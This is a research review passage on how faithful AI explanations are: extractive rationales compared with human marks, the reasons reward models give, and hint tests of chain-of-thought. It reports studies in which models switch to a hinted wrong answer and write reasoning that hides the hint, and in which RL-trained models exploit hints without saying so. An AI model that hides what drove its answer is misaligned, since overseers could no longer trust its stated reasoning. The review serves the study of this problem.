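On FEVER, the words that models name match human annotations less well than random words do. One claim was that the Lincoln-Douglas debates took place in Alton, Illinois. Annotators marked "Alton, on, October, 15" in the evidence, while Mistral named "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates", which mostly repeat the claim's topic. Models also sometimes named the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 43.2%.

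For these agreement scores, the researchers asked each model for the reasons behind the correct label, even when the model had given a different one. Before fine-tuning, the open models were right on only 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI examples, so most of their word lists were for a label they hadn't given. Agreement on those examples can't be evidence about how the model reached its own answer.

For the faithfulness test, Fayyaz and colleagues did ask about the model's own prediction. They masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed. This is a coarser version of comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in confidence. Before fine-tuning, the test was of little use on e-SNLI and FEVER because Mistral and Llama 2 gave nearly every text the same label. Even masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of their predictions. The next table shows the percentage of predictions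 that changed after fine-tuning, again averaged over the open models.

| Dataset | Named words | Input-times-gradient | Human-marked words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 23.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| FEVER | 9.0 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Medical biographies | 13.0 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 3.0 |

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, masking the words that people had marked changed the prediction more often than masking the words the model had named. On e-SNLI, masking the words that Mistral and Llama 3 named changed the prediction less often than masking random words.

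Part of the gap may come from short lists. The researchers capped the number of masked words, but they masked fewer when a model named too few words or named words that weren't in the text. Some gaps are also small. For Llama 3 on the biographies, the difference between named words and input-times-gradient is about three texts.

### A study with the opposite result

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that the words a model names as its rationale can be more faithful than attribution scores. The paper has since been revised to include Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They mostly asked for these words only when the model had answered correctly, so that it wouldn't have to explain a label it didn't give. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match.

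Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences. For news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. It was higher there for signs with clear keywords, such as excessive overtime, than for abuse of vulnerability. For claims about climate change, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.36, so a low score on this task is weak evidence against the models.

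To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words one after another and tracked how strongly the model preferred its answer. Over the first 5% to 10% of the text, masking the words the model had named lowered this preference fastest. However, the model's list didn't rank the words, so the researchers used the test itself to order them, masking those with the largest effect first. For the attribution scores, they masked words in the order the scores ranked them. The named words had a much weaker effect when masked in random order, so much of their lead probably comes from the ordering.

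The attribution scores were also at a disadvantage because they were often highest for formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens every text. These tokens are necessary for the model's processing but are not evidence for a label.

The human-marked words got the same favourable ordering as the named ones. The named words were at least as faithful as the human-marked words overall, particularly early on, which contradicts Fayyaz and colleagues. The studies differ in fine-tuning, in whether they included wrong answers, and in how they masked words, so it's hard to tell which difference matters.

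### Reward models that reach the right verdict for other reasons

Reward models judge other language models' answers, and developers use these judgments in training. A generative reward model reads two answers, writes its reasons and picks the better one. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well these reasons match the reasons people give. They call this match rationale consistency.

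They started from 1,000 comparisons for which expert annotators had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, between three and seven per comparison. The model under test listed its five most important reasons, and another language model scored how fully each one matched each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason could count towards only one point, so a single vague reason couldn't match several. The measure is

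rationale consistency = average of (S / number of human points),

where S is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching achieves. It resembles recall, since wrong reasons cost nothing except a place on the list. With only five reasons, a comparison with seven human points can score at most 5/7, or 0.71.

In one comparison, two answers offered short adverts for a game called "Tips", with a length limit of 100. The annotators preferred the second answer. They noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the annotators' four points, for a score of 0.75, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji and the clear labels, and noted that the second answer described itself as under 100 characters,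 but did not check the length.

Overall, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but differed in rationale consistency. The best of the 19 models tested scored under 40% on consistency, though newer models may do better. A model can name a real fault that no annotator mentioned, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. A human baseline, such as the score of one annotator's reasons against another's, would make these results easier to interpret.

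The scores seem stable. Using two different models as matchers gave almost identical results, and the ranking of reward models was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on human reasons. The models list their reasons in order of importance, so average precision can be used again. If the first, second and fourth reasons match three of four human points, average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. The model received its average precision as the reward if its verdict was correct, and zero otherwise. The table compares rationale consistency after this training and after training on verdicts alone.

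| Training | Expert comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons less like people's. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding human reasons to the training reversed this, and raised the larger model's average accuracy on two other benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%. The researchers didn't try mismatched human reasons as a control, so it isn't certain that the content of the reasons produced the gain.

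They describe models like o3-mini as right for the wrong reasons. Rationale consistency can't establish that, because it measures whether a model's stated reasons agree with human ones, not whether the model used them. Perhaps o3-mini's verdict did depend on the missing name, and its list of reasons failed to reflect that. To find out, someone would have to add the name to the first answer and see whether the verdict changed. Another of their experiments suggests that a model's reasons and verdicts can diverge. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

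Later work has refined the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a verdict between two answers is a weak training signal because a model with an unreliable critique can still pick the right one. Their method generates a checklist for each comparison and scores the critique by

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points it covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A wrong point therefore costs twice as much as a missing one. This beat the earlier rationale-consistency training on all seven benchmarks, although that baseline could use only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while the new method also used 48,000 without.

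A model's written reasons can also support a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, measures whether the reasons imply the judge's own verdict and how much of the human reasoning they cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on implying the verdict, at 86.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on covering the human reasoning, at 39.3. Among verdicts that people disagreed with, 65.8% of the rationales still implied the judge's verdict, so checking only whether the reasons support the conclusion would miss most of these errors.

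### Changing the input and reading the reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, unlike a list of words requested after the answer is given. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task.

An intervention can test written reasons without any human marks. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The result is

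acknowledgment rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches.

For example, *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a number-sequence problem on which all seven models tested changed their answer from 1, which was correct, to 0, which a hint suggested. Most then wrote a justification for 0 that didn't mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. These features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationale acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In another experiment,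 reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but their rationales mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that contained a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

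In a rougher check based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually short and may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases from the same data, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't.

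Young ran each question without a hint only once, so the test can't rule out that some answers would have changed to the hinted option anyway. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would be correct. Repeating the unhinted question would show how often this happens. It may also be much easier for a model to name a professor's suggestion than a shortcut from training, such as "waiter". The test doesn't need correct labels, though, so researchers can run it on unfamiliar data.

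### Deciding whether the reasons mention the hint

The acknowledgment rate depends on which classifier is used to judge the reasoning. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Keyword matching alone gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models for cases without a keyword match gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The table breaks down the last two rates by type of hint.

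| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A metadata tag contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion is probably large because the two methods measure different things. A keyword match shows only that the reasoning mentions the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor. A model might write that the professor suggests B but then argue for B on other grounds, which would pass only the keyword test.

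The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B is first with keywords and the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% and 74.8% respectively, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39%. Young cautions that the 39% also comes from different prompts and another version of the model, so only the other two scores are directly comparable.

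### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that affected an answer, but what it does describe may be accurate. They support this with three experiments on models that didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers.

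First, they applied other tests to the reasoning texts that had failed. One replaces the whole text with an ellipsis and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Another trains the model to unlearn individual steps and checks whether its answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed texts passed the ellipsis test. At least half of the failed Llama-3.2-3B texts that could be put through the unlearning test passed it.

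These tests measure different things. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, writes a misleading argument for B, and then follows that argument. Removing the argument changes the answer, so the answer depends on it, but someone reading the argument still doesn't learn why the model argued for B.

In the second experiment, Zaman and Srivastava generated up to 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k switched responses mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the two other small models, and hardly rose for hints in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness.

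Simple probability can produce the same curves. If each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. With a 0.1% chance per response, it is only 0.016, so the curve looks flat. The curves may therefore differ in shape only because the base rates differ, and a user who reads one response would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

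The third experiment is more convincing. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning),

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning).

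The hinted reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, and it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at first, 0.30 after adding only the hint, and 0.60 after swapping in only the hinted reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and didn't just justify one the model had already settled on.

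These experiments used an unreliable language model to decide whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first experiment on texts without any hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

Training a model to score better on one faithfulness measure doesn't reliably improve its score on another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models on one measure at a time and then checked the others. Among four measures that alter the reasoning text, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second, compared with 36 if gains and losses were equally likely. Training on the unlearning test improved text-based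 measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases.

One of their measures also uses cosine similarity, but without human annotations. It calculates how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the reasoning, then takes the cosine between the two lists. A high value means that the answer and the reasoning draw on the same parts of the input, but not that the reasoning describes those parts correctly.

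Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. It is therefore still unknown whether models trained on the study's measures would be more likely to mention a hint that changed their answer.
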